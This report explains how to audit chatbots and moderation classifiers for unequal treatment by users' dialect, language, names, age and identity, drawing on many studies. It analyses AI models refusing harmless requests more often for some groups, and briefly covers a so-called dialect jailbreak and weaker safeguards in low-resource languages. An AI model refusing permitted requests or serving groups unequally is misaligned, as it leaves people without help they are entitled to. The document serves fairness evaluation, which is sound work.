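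Because the questions had known answers, accuracy didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The questions also stayed the same, so the study isolates the model's reaction to a description of the user. A person whose English really is weak might get even worse help, because the model could also misunderstand the question. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be different today.

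### Names and memory

A name is a subtler signal. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used names to study how ChatGPT treated its users. "First-person fairness" means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research concerned decisions about other people, such as job applicants. The method for gender works roughly as follows:

1. Take a request and generate answers for users with different names, such as John and Amanda.
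2. Show the answers to GPT-4o without the names.
3. Ask whether giving one answer to men and the other to women would reflect a harmful stereotype, and in which direction.
4. Subtract the cases where the stereotype runs the opposite way, since random differences between answers should produce both directions equally often.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) covered millions of real requests, six models and 66 tasks, with names that suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. It found that accuracy was about the same for all groups. Names led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task on older models. Story writing was the most affected. OpenAI added the method to its standard evaluations and said the results would inform deployment decisions.

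A test the size of the running example would almost certainly miss an effect this rare. At a rate of 0.1%, 40 prompts have only a 4% chance of producing even one harmful stereotype.

Another limitation is the judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. It also flagged fewer racial stereotypes, which could be because there were fewer or because it missed more. If a judge caught 90% of gender stereotypes and 50% of racial ones, gender stereotypes would appear 1.8 times as common even if the true rates were equal.

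Names are also a weak signal of some attributes, so a small effect here doesn't rule out a larger one from a stated age or a dialect. The study mainly covered English conversations and common US names. Stored memory is a useful alternative for the chatbot team. ChatGPT, for example, can remember facts such as a user's name from earlier conversations. The team could add "is 72 years old" to the memory and leave the request unchanged, so the user doesn't mention their age for no reason. The other remembered facts should be the same for every group.

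### Dialect and the matched guise

Since the 1960s, linguists have studied attitudes to dialect with the *matched-guise* technique. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the classic version, the same person speaks in both recordings, so voice and personality can't explain differences in the listeners' judgments.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this for language models. They gave models texts, such as tweets, in African American English or standardized American English, and asked for predictions about the writer. For a word such as "intelligent", the basic measure is the average over pairs of texts of

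log [ probability of the word after the African American English text / probability after the standard text ]

A negative score means that the model associates the word more with the standard text. In one version, each standard text was a translation of a text in African American English, which held the meaning constant. In the other, the meanings weren't matched, so the texts also reflected differences in what people choose to write about. This second version is closer to real use but can't separate the effect of dialect from that of topic.

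According to Haq and Saldías, the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. A test that only stated the user's race would have missed the problem. But the experiment measured what a model predicts about a writer, which may differ from how well it helps them.

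#### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Haq and Saldías compared the two signals, stated identity and dialect, in requests to a chatbot. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. Each model continued 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Each opening was paired with six different instructions, so the two models gave 26,628 answers in total. Three instructions stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". The other three were written in standard English, Singaporean English and African American English. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

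Stating a Black identity increased refusals and made the answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. The dialect instructions reduced refusals to almost zero and made the answers slightly more similar to the original but more negative, particularly about politics and religion. An auditor would therefore report that the models underserve Black users if the test used stated identities, but that they refuse these users less than anyone else if it used dialect.

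The study calls the second effect a "dialect jailbreak", after the tricks people use to get around a model's safety rules. The term is probably too strong, because the Wikipedia openings are mostly harmless, so the dialect mainly removed needless refusals. Only a separate test with harmful prompts would show whether dialect also makes a model answer dangerous requests.

The three stated identities differ by only one word, so they are easy to compare. Comparing users who state an identity with users who write in a dialect is harder, because the stated profiles also describe the user as a male sales executive and the dialect instructions don't. The dialect instructions are also more casual than the standard one. Any of these differences could affect refusals.

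The test also uses only one wording for each dialect. With 2,219 prompts and a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is under half a percentage point, but it covers only variation between prompts. Another speaker's phrasing might have a different effect, and the data can't show how different. Haq and Saldías chose not to recruit native speakers because free writing could change the difficulty of the task. They present the results as reactions to dialect cues, not to natural speech. Their prompts also use the dialect only in the instruction, whereas a real user would write the whole request in it.

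### Asking a model to play the user

A model can also simulate users. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had six models complete a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 women. The personas matched the overall demographics of 627 real US women who had completed the same questionnaire. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused any of the personas. The table shows the refusal counts, with 95% Wilson intervals calculated from them.

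| Persona | Refused at least once in three runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Other" race | 30 of 40 (75.0%) | 60% to 86% |
| Black | 33 of 187 (17.6%) | 13% to 24% |
| White | 20 of 246 (8.1%) | 5% to 12% |
| Aged 15–18 | 21 of 35 (60.0%) | 44% to 74% |
| Aged 19–24 | 14 of 212 (6.6%) | 4% to 11% |
| Less than high school | 30 of 49 (61.2%) | 47% to 74% |
| Some college | 14 of 330 (4.2%) | 3% to 7% |

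The "other" cell is as small as those in the running example, but its gap with the white personas (67 points, with an interval of about 51 to 78) is too large to be due to chance.

These percentages overstate how often the model refused, because they count every persona it refused at least once in three runs. It refused 17.1% of personas by that measure, but an average of 9.1% in a single run. It refused 60 personas once, 30 twice and 17 all three times. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.42 between runs, so three runs of one persona provided about as much information as 1.6 independent personas. The racial gap remains after this correction. Even if the repeated refusals were distributed across racial groups in the way that would shrink the gap most, the model would still have refused "other" personas in at least 25% of runs and white ones in at most 8%.

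The cause of the gap is less clear. The instruction followed the template "You are a {race} woman in the US". If the label "Other" was inserted unchanged, the instruction began "You are a Other woman", and the odd wording could itself have triggered refusals. Some of the apparent education gap may also be due to age. None of the 35 teenage personas could have a degree and at most seven could have some college education, so at least 28 had a high-school education or less.

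The study assigns the identity to the model, so like other tests of this kind, it doesn't measure how Llama treats users. Llama could be refusing to impersonate someone, and a real user would never encounter that kind of refusal.

The questionnaire answers also show why simulated users can mislead. The real Black women worried less about being judged than the real white women did, but four of the five models in the main analysis gave Black personas more worries than white ones. Asked how often they had withheld information about their abortion from someone close, 36% of the real women answered "never", an answer no model ever gave. The models could recall their assigned attributes at least 96% of the time, so forgetting them doesn't explain the mismatch. A team that asks a model to write as an older Indian woman may similarly get a stereotype, and would then be testing how well the chatbot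 treats that stereotype instead of how well it treats real older Indian women.

### Recruited people and the mix of requests

Recruiting people solves this problem but gives up some control. One compromise is to fix the 40 questions and ask several older women who write in Hindi to put them into their own words. Someone else can check that the meaning hasn't changed. If each woman rewrites several questions, the team has to allow for similarities between prompts by the same writer, as described earlier for any clustered test.

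Letting people ask whatever they like is more realistic, but some groups may then make more harmful requests than others. The adjustment for prompt mix that Al Hasan and Biswas used can correct for this. Written as a formula, it is

adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on harmless requests × overall harmless share) + (refusal rate on harmful requests × overall harmful share)

Suppose the team recruits two groups of testers, who make 100 requests each.

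| | Writing in Hindi | Writing in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Harmful requests refused | 18 of 20 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All requests refused | 26% | 39% |
| Adjusted refusal rate | 34% | 30.5% |

Before the adjustment, the model seems stricter with people who write in English. Overall, 70% of the requests are harmless, so the adjusted rate for Hindi is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%, and the model now seems stricter with people who write in Hindi. But the adjusted gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the test doesn't establish that the model is stricter with either group.

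Al Hasan and Biswas define a group's "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap" as its observed refusal rate minus its adjusted rate, which here is −8 points for Hindi and +8.5 for English. Despite its name, it measures how much the mix of requests distorted a group's rate, not how differently the model treated the groups.

To compare needless refusals, the team can use the 10% and the 5% in the first row. The adjusted rate combines needless refusals with justified ones, so two groups could have the same adjusted rate even if the model refused more of one group's harmless requests and answered more of its harmful ones. Neither comparison corrects for differences among the harmless requests, so a group whose harmless questions sound more dangerous will still get more refusals.

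### Changing the person whom a request is about

Studies of people mentioned in prompts usually keep the mix of requests the same across groups by changing only the group's name. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* used 800 templates for each of 41 groups and 400 for each of 24 intersectional groups. The standard error of a refusal rate is therefore at most 1.8 percentage points for the single groups and 2.5 for the intersectional ones. Every request was harmful, such as asking for an argument that a group doesn't deserve good jobs. A higher refusal rate therefore means more protection for the people mentioned, whereas in the running example it means worse service for the user.

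When both attributes had high refusal rates, as with Mexican transgender men, the combined rate typically fell between the two. An additive model would usually predict a rate above both. For example, if the overall rate is 50% and the rates for the two attributes are 60% and 65%, adding the two differences gives 75%, but the pattern in the study would suggest a rate between 60% and 65%. If refusals of users follow the same pattern, a regression on separate attributes could overestimate refusal rates for people with several disadvantages.

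Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, looked at what happens when a second attribute enters an existing test question. They created 479,066 modified questions, for example by changing "female employee" to "older female employee", and tested ten models. For questions with a correct answer, they report two rates:

- *Aggravation* is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong.
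- *Masking* is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct.

These rates can show changes that don't appear in the average. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and adding an age makes 19 of the correct answers wrong and 19 of the wrong answers correct. Accuracy is still 95%, but aggravation is 2% (19 of 950) and masking is 38% (19 of 50). The researchers found changes in both directions even when average accuracy hardly changed.

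Some of these changes would occur even if the question stayed the same. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked six models the same questions several times and found that some models answered more consistently than others. The chatbot team should send some prompts twice without changing them, and count only the changes beyond what this repetition produces.

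Boufaied and colleagues also found that when a question lacked enough information, the models usually answered correctly that they couldn't tell. This left too few other answers to compare groups informatively. Tests of how a model treats different users have the same problem when refusal rates are low, because there are too few refusals to compare.

### When a different answer is intended

Age is a special case because a developer may want its model to treat a 15-year-old differently from an adult. It may be right for the model to refuse to give a teenager cocktail recipes, but refusing to explain how to dispose of old painkillers is harder to defend, since the teenager still has a dangerous drug and doesn't know how to get rid of it safely.

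In the abortion questionnaire, Llama wrote in some of its refusals that the request involved a minor. But Sharma and colleagues used an age band of 15 to 18, which includes 18-year-old adults, and the real study had also included women in this band. Teenagers may have nobody else to ask about reproductive health, so even a refusal based on age could do harm.

The method of detecting refusals can also distort comparisons between user groups. When Li and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", they found that personas aged 13 to 17 had the fewest refusals of any age group. But GPT-3.5 often declined by changing the subject, which a keyword search misses. A team that relied on keywords could conclude that the model was most helpful to minors when it was only declining more gently.

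Before the test, the team can separate the prompts that the policy says to answer differently by age from those it doesn't. Most requests would call for the same help at every age, and any age gap in refusals on these would count as a safety performance gap. For the rest, the team would write down the right answer for each age and measure how often the model departs from it. Refusing an adult would count as a needless refusal, and giving a minor the adult answer would count as a harmful answer. Testing the model with users aged 17 and 18 would show whether it changes its answers at the age the policy sets.

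If the product guesses users' ages, the test should cover its mistakes too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly identifies 45 of them but also mistakes 5% of the 950 adults for minors. It would then restrict 45 minors and about 48 adults. If most of these adults were young women who write informally, a rule about age would create a gap between groups of adults.

### Guessing a user's group from a name or address

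An auditor can make similar mistakes when testing with real users, for example in a limited trial, if nobody has asked them which groups they belong to. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study what happens to error rates when analysts guess race instead. One common US method combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighborhood, and produces a probability for each of six groups. The analyst can use these probabilities as weights:

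weighted refusal rate = sum of the probabilities for refused users / sum of the probabilities for all users

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users belong to a group, and each makes one harmless request. The model refuses 25 of the 200 members (12.5%) and 40 of the 800 others (5%). The method gives members an average probability of 0.6 of belonging to the group and gives the others 0.1, whether or not the model refused them. The probabilities add up to 200, so the method gets the size of the group exactly right. But the weighted refusal rate is

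(25 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1) / 200 = 9.5%

The same calculation for non-members gives 5.75%. The estimated gap is 3.75 points, half the true 7.5, because each group's figure includes some people from the other. Adding more users would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. Combining guessed attributes misclassifies more users. If guesses about age and gender are each right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are right for only 64% of users.

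Wastvedt and colleagues derive a formula for the bias. Applied to refusals of harmless requests, it is

bias = [ (1 − W) × R × e₁ − W × (1 − R) × e₂ ] / S

W is the weighted rate, R is the refusal rate for all users and S is the group's true share of users. The average error in the probabilities is e₁ for users the model refused and e₂ for users it answered. In the example, W is 9.5%, R is 6.5%, S is 20%, e₁ is −9.2 points and e₂ is +0.6 points. This gives a bias of −3 points, the difference between 9.5% and 12.5%.

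The auditor can't calculate e₁ and e₂ without knowing the true groups, so the researchers suggest trying a range of plausible values and using the bootstrap to add sampling error. If the auditor allows for errors of up to 5 points in e₁ and 1 point in e₂, the group's rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 11.4% before sampling error is added. The true rate of 12.5% is still outside this range because e₁ is larger than the auditor assumed. Asking a sample of users about their identity would help the auditor estimate the errors more accurately.

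Guessing can also exaggerate a gap, particularly if the chatbot reacts to names. Suppose 120 of the 200 members have names typical of their group and a probability of 0.9, and the other 80 have a probability of 0.15. The average is still 0.6. If all 25 refusals went to people with typical names, the weighted rate would be 13.3% and the gap would be 8.4 points. The auditor would slightly overstate the group's refusal rate and miss that the model refused no members whose names were hard to recognize.

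## Dialect and language in content moderation

Many chatbot products include a *moderation classifier*, a separate program that scores text for harm and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. It can block a user's request before the request reaches the main model. Social media companies use similar programs to remove posts. A *guard model* is a newer kind of moderation classifier, built from a language model and usually meant to screen users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers.

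A classifier can fail a group by flagging harmless posts that members of the group write, or by missing abuse aimed at them. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless posts it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful posts it lets through.

### Why one error rate isn't enough

Suppose three groups each receive 10,000 posts from their own members, and 1% of the posts are harmful. The classifier treats the groups differently.

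| Group | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 80 of 278 (29%) |
| B | 80 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 (4%) | 80 of 476 (17%) |
| C | 40 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 40 of 238 (17%) |

Because harmful posts are rare, most flags are wrong even for group A. Groups B and C have the same share of correct flags, but group B loses twice as many harmless posts as A, while group C sees three times as much harmful material (60 posts instead of 20). A reviewer who looked only at flagged posts couldn't tell these two problems apart.

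Reducing one type of error can also increase the other. If the company raises the threshold for group B, it will remove fewer harmless posts but also catch less abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, therefore recommend reporting both error rates for every language and dialect. All three have ties to a company that develops harm-detection software, though they tested only open systems from other developers.

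### The 2019 studies

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from tweets in African American English, a variety many Black Americans use that has its own grammar and vocabulary. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that paid online workers had labeled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words with a statistical model. The estimated probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

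They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Among hateful or offensive tweets, it labeled 1.1% of those in African American English as harmless, compared with 7.9% of those in English typical of white users.

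Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because it was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). These figures are compatible only if annotators had labeled at least about 88% of the African American English test tweets offensive. A classifier that flags nearly everything will usually match those labels.

The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections. Tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". When the researchers compared users by self-reported race, the ratio for "offensive" was 1.5. A smaller ratio makes sense, since many African Americans don't tweet in the dialect.

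In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets and compared its output on 1.1 million tweets in black-aligned language and 14.5 million in white-aligned language. In nine of 11 harmful categories, the classifiers flagged significantly more of the black-aligned tweets. The gaps were largest for one dataset, whose classifier labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets.

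Differences in vocabulary could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared tweets that contained the same word. The gaps were usually smaller but often remained. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier labeled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with a reclaimed form of a racial slur, another classifier labeled a smaller share of black-aligned tweets (57.8%) than white-aligned ones (64.5%) as hate speech.

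Davidson and colleagues had no labels for these tweets, so they could measure how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets but not how often the classifiers were wrong. Sap and colleagues could calculate error rates for their two collections, but only by treating the annotators' labels as correct.

### What happens when annotators know the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested the labels themselves by having new annotators rate 1,351 tweets. One set saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each set rated every tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

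| Information given | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only condition were significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". The tweets were the same in each condition, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the writer.

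The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### From labels to errors

The two studies suggest how the bias gets into a classifier:

1. Researchers search for posts containing words that often appear in abuse. Some of these words are common in African American English, so the search also collects many harmless posts in the dialect.
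2. Annotators read each post without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Those unfamiliar with the dialect label some harmless posts offensive.
3. The classifier learns whatever predicts the labels, which can include words and spellings that only mark the dialect.
4. A harmless post with these features gets a higher score, and the classifier flags it if the score passes the threshold.

Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool that Google's parent company developed and has since deprecated. The tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

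Error rates can also differ between dialects because the training data lacks dialect text, even if the labels are unbiased. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a small filter for image-generation prompts, giving each dialect prompt the same label as the standard English prompt it came from. When they trained the filter on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for five English dialects differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training data was in dialect, the average difference was about 0.1 points.

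Moderating real posts would probably take more dialect data than this, because the harmful and harmless prompts were unusually easy to tell apart. The harmful ones came from a benchmark of risky requests and the harmless ones from photo captions.

### When the test has the same bias

If annotators misread a dialect, their labels are also a poor standard for testing. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts in African American English, of which 100 are abusive. Annotators label all 100 correctly, but they also label 90 of the 900 harmless posts abusive. A classifier that reproduces these labels exactly will have a measured false-positive rate of zero, but its actual false-positive rate will be 10%.

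The test would even penalize a developer for fixing this. A new classifier that made no mistakes would pass the 90 harmless posts, but its measured miss rate would be 47%, because those posts are among the 190 that the test counts as abusive.

Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't eliminate dialect bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 pairs of messages with the same content in standard and African American English. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, with an average gap of 9 percentage points across models, and all 19 labeled them angry more often. The results were consistent across models, but the models were all tested on the same 20 pairs, so it is less clear how well the findings apply to other messages.

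Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels, is unlikely to reveal such a bias. If the sample had ten posts in the dialect, a 9-point gap would produce about one extra wrong label. The human labels might also contain the same mistake.

Matched pairs avoid some of this difficulty. If messages in two dialects mean the same thing, a classifier should treat them alike, whatever the correct label is. Someone who knows both dialects still has to confirm that the meanings match, and a pair test can't show whether the classifier is wrong about both versions.

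### Better labels and better training

Telling annotators a text's likely dialect takes little effort, and the 2019 experiment suggests that it changes their labels. But *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, cautions that this information can sometimes reinforce annotators' prejudices instead of correcting for them.

Hiring annotators who speak the dialect addresses the cause more directly. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African American English are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Sap and colleagues used. Hiring by race might not help, though. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race didn't affect their ratings of posts in African American English, but their beliefs about race did. Subject expertise isn't enough either. Feminist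 and anti-racism activists labeled one of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets, yet the classifier trained on it still labeled black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

Developers can also keep every annotator's label, instead of only the majority's, to see which cases are contested. In one French hate-speech test that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers had judged that 55% of the cases officially labeled harmless were hateful. A developer who had only the official labels would count every flag on those cases as a mistake.

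A related idea is to give the classifier more context. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions of the six systems that could take them, performance improved for four and worsened for two.

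Google's ShieldGemma improved the most. Its F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the target cases with few false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for reclaimed uses. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Some of the gain therefore came from greater leniency towards both, including real abuse. A definition also doesn't give the model information about who is speaking to whom.

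Other remedies change how the classifier is trained. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of African American English. This greatly reduced false positives for text in that dialect and had little effect on overall performance. If the labels used to measure performance were biased, some of the small drop may have occurred because the classifier stopped reproducing labeling errors.

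Kim and colleagues showed their filter equal numbers of examples from each dialect during training. When 99.5% of the available data was in standard English, this reduced the average gap in false positives from 5.2 to 3.0 points. However, the results varied widely between the ten training runs, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 5.6 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Adding more real dialect data reduced the gap much more reliably.

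### Languages that companies serve poorly

Both errors seem to be common for many languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, compares four cases: Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil, Quechua (a group of Indigenous South American languages), and the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The researchers interviewed moderators and company staff, among others, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

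In the survey, 58% of the Tamil group said a platform had removed or restricted their content, compared with 42% of the Quechua group, 41% of the Maghrebi Arabic group and 22% of the Kiswahili group. The Tamil group was also the most worried about hate speech, with 82% expressing concern. These figures are self-reported, and some of the removals may have been justified. The survey also had no English-speaking comparison group, so it can't show how much worse the service is in these languages than in English.

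Based on the interviews, many errors occur because companies often have moderators from one country review posts from a whole region, including posts in dialects they don't speak. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated. The lack of moderation helps people avoid wrongful removals, but it also leaves abuse in Quechua online. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language, and its users seemed more satisfied. It is unclear whether a much larger company could do the same.

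Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 people who build language or moderation tools for the same four cases. One problem with automated tools is stemming, which reduces words to their roots. It can reduce a Tamil word for "nipples", which is often used in sexual harassment, to a root meaning "sprout", so the classifier misses the harassment.

*Code-switching*, or mixing languages in one message, causes further errors. People also often write Tamil or Arabic in Latin letters. Programs that collect training data may misclassify such text as English, leaving too little of it in the dataset.

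Developers often try to fill the gap with machine translation, but the translations can be out of date or favor one region. Kenyan researchers complained that Google Translate used old forms of Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English, while Tanzanian researchers complained that it used Kenyan Sheng at all. Hateful language also changes quickly. During Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis, people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), but by the 2022 election they had adapted a phrase from a popular song. A dataset translated from English is unlikely to contain either expression.

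### What guard models claim to cover

Developers now claim that their guard models support many languages. According to Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard's developers report that it covers 17 languages, and Alibaba reports 119 for Qwen3Guard. PolyGuardPrompts, a common test, has only 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi but not Tamil, Swahili or Quechua. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the test as human-checked machine translations of English data, plus some real multilingual conversations.

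Even on this test, a good score in English doesn't guarantee a good score in other languages. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100, that *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports for harmful prompts.

| Guard model | English | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict setting) | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.8 | 52.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.4 | 58.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 56.6 | 40.5 |

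WildGuard and Qwen3Guard score almost the same in English but 33 points apart in Arabic. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, and called English results a "deceptive ceiling".

F1 scores also combine the two kinds of error. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports them separately for a small guard model that screens chatbots' answers. The model missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English. The test used the same 1,709 conversations in every language, with about 284 harmful answers, so the model missed about 63 in Hindi and 13 in English. It could do worse on new conversations, because its developers had used its failures on this benchmark to generate extra training data.

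#### Tests that native speakers wrote or checked

Sabadin and colleagues used a different kind of test, with cases that native speakers had written or validated in 11 languages. Some cases were harmless but looked like hate speech, such as those that quoted a hateful remark to criticize it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Each cell of the table shows the share of harmless look-alikes flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate missed.

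| Language | List of offensive words | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

Qwen3Guard performs much worse in Arabic here than on the translated test. Translation may not be the main reason, because the model sizes and tasks also differ, but the contrast shows that a single multilingual score can establish little.

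A larger model improved hate speech detection much more in some languages than in others. Each system's score is how often it rated a hateful case above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average score in nine languages from 65% to 81%. In Arabic the score rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers judged the same cases correctly 86% of the time in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the cases were not too ambiguous to classify.

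All three systems in the table flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate in Hindi, or tied for the most. An auditor who reported only false positives could wrongly conclude that the systems treat Hindi speakers best. The chatbot team should test its filter on Hindi in both scripts, using harmful messages as well as its 40 harmless prompts.

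Sabadin and colleagues also conclude that PolyGuard over-flags and under-protects Arabic. The evidence for under-protection is strong, but the gap in false positives between languages was 12.3 points, slightly less than the 12.6 or so they calculate chance alone would produce. The study also used the models to moderate hate speech, whereas their developers built them to screen requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy.

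### Does the 2019 dialect result hold for newer systems?

Newer studies have reproduced the 2019 pattern only in part. Kim and colleagues' main experiment used GPT-5.4 to translate 4,616 image-generation prompts into five English dialects. One open filter flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety common among Mexican Americans. The rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower. Adding typos to the standard prompts hardly changed the false-positive rate, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

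OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that other developers can use, made the opposite error, missing most harmful prompts. It flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught just 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Its catch rate also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. More than a third of the drop for African American English also occurred with typos, so only the rest seems specific to the dialect. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, so real dialect writing might produce larger or smaller gaps.

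Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs comes closer to the original concern. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Across all the systems, agreement with community members was low, often no better than chance, and lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. However, the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the community, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 did not receive this information. The study also compares different slurs, not the same message in two dialects.

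None of these experiments tests Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard on matched messages in standard and African American English. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a fairness audit of four commercial classifiers, covers attributes such as gender and ethnicity but only in English. A team that relies on a newer guard model would need to run the dialect test itself, using matched messages, both harmless and harmful, that speakers of each dialect have written or checked.

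## Harmful answers and needless refusals across languages

A moderation classifier only decides whether text gets through, so a team must also test what the main model answers in each language. In 2023, researchers found that language models had weaker safeguards in *low-resource languages*, which are languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Burmese. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) still saw this pattern across the 50 studies they reviewed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*.

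### How large the gap is in newer models

The gap between languages is wide in small, older models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models from 2024 in 23 languages, which they grouped by how much web text exists in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages with the most text, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Hindi, and 43.9% in the languages with the least. In that last group, they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests. The judge tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

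Some newer models show no gap on public tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on 670 prompts in English and on 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, and most other models changed by 0.04 or less. The four languages include English, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are. Without English, Gemini 2.5 Flash averages about 0.49, a gap of 0.16 rather than 0.12.

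Because scores are rounded, a model could also score 1.00 with up to 13 entirely unsafe answers out of 2,680. If all 13 were in one language, the model would fail on 2% of prompts in that language.

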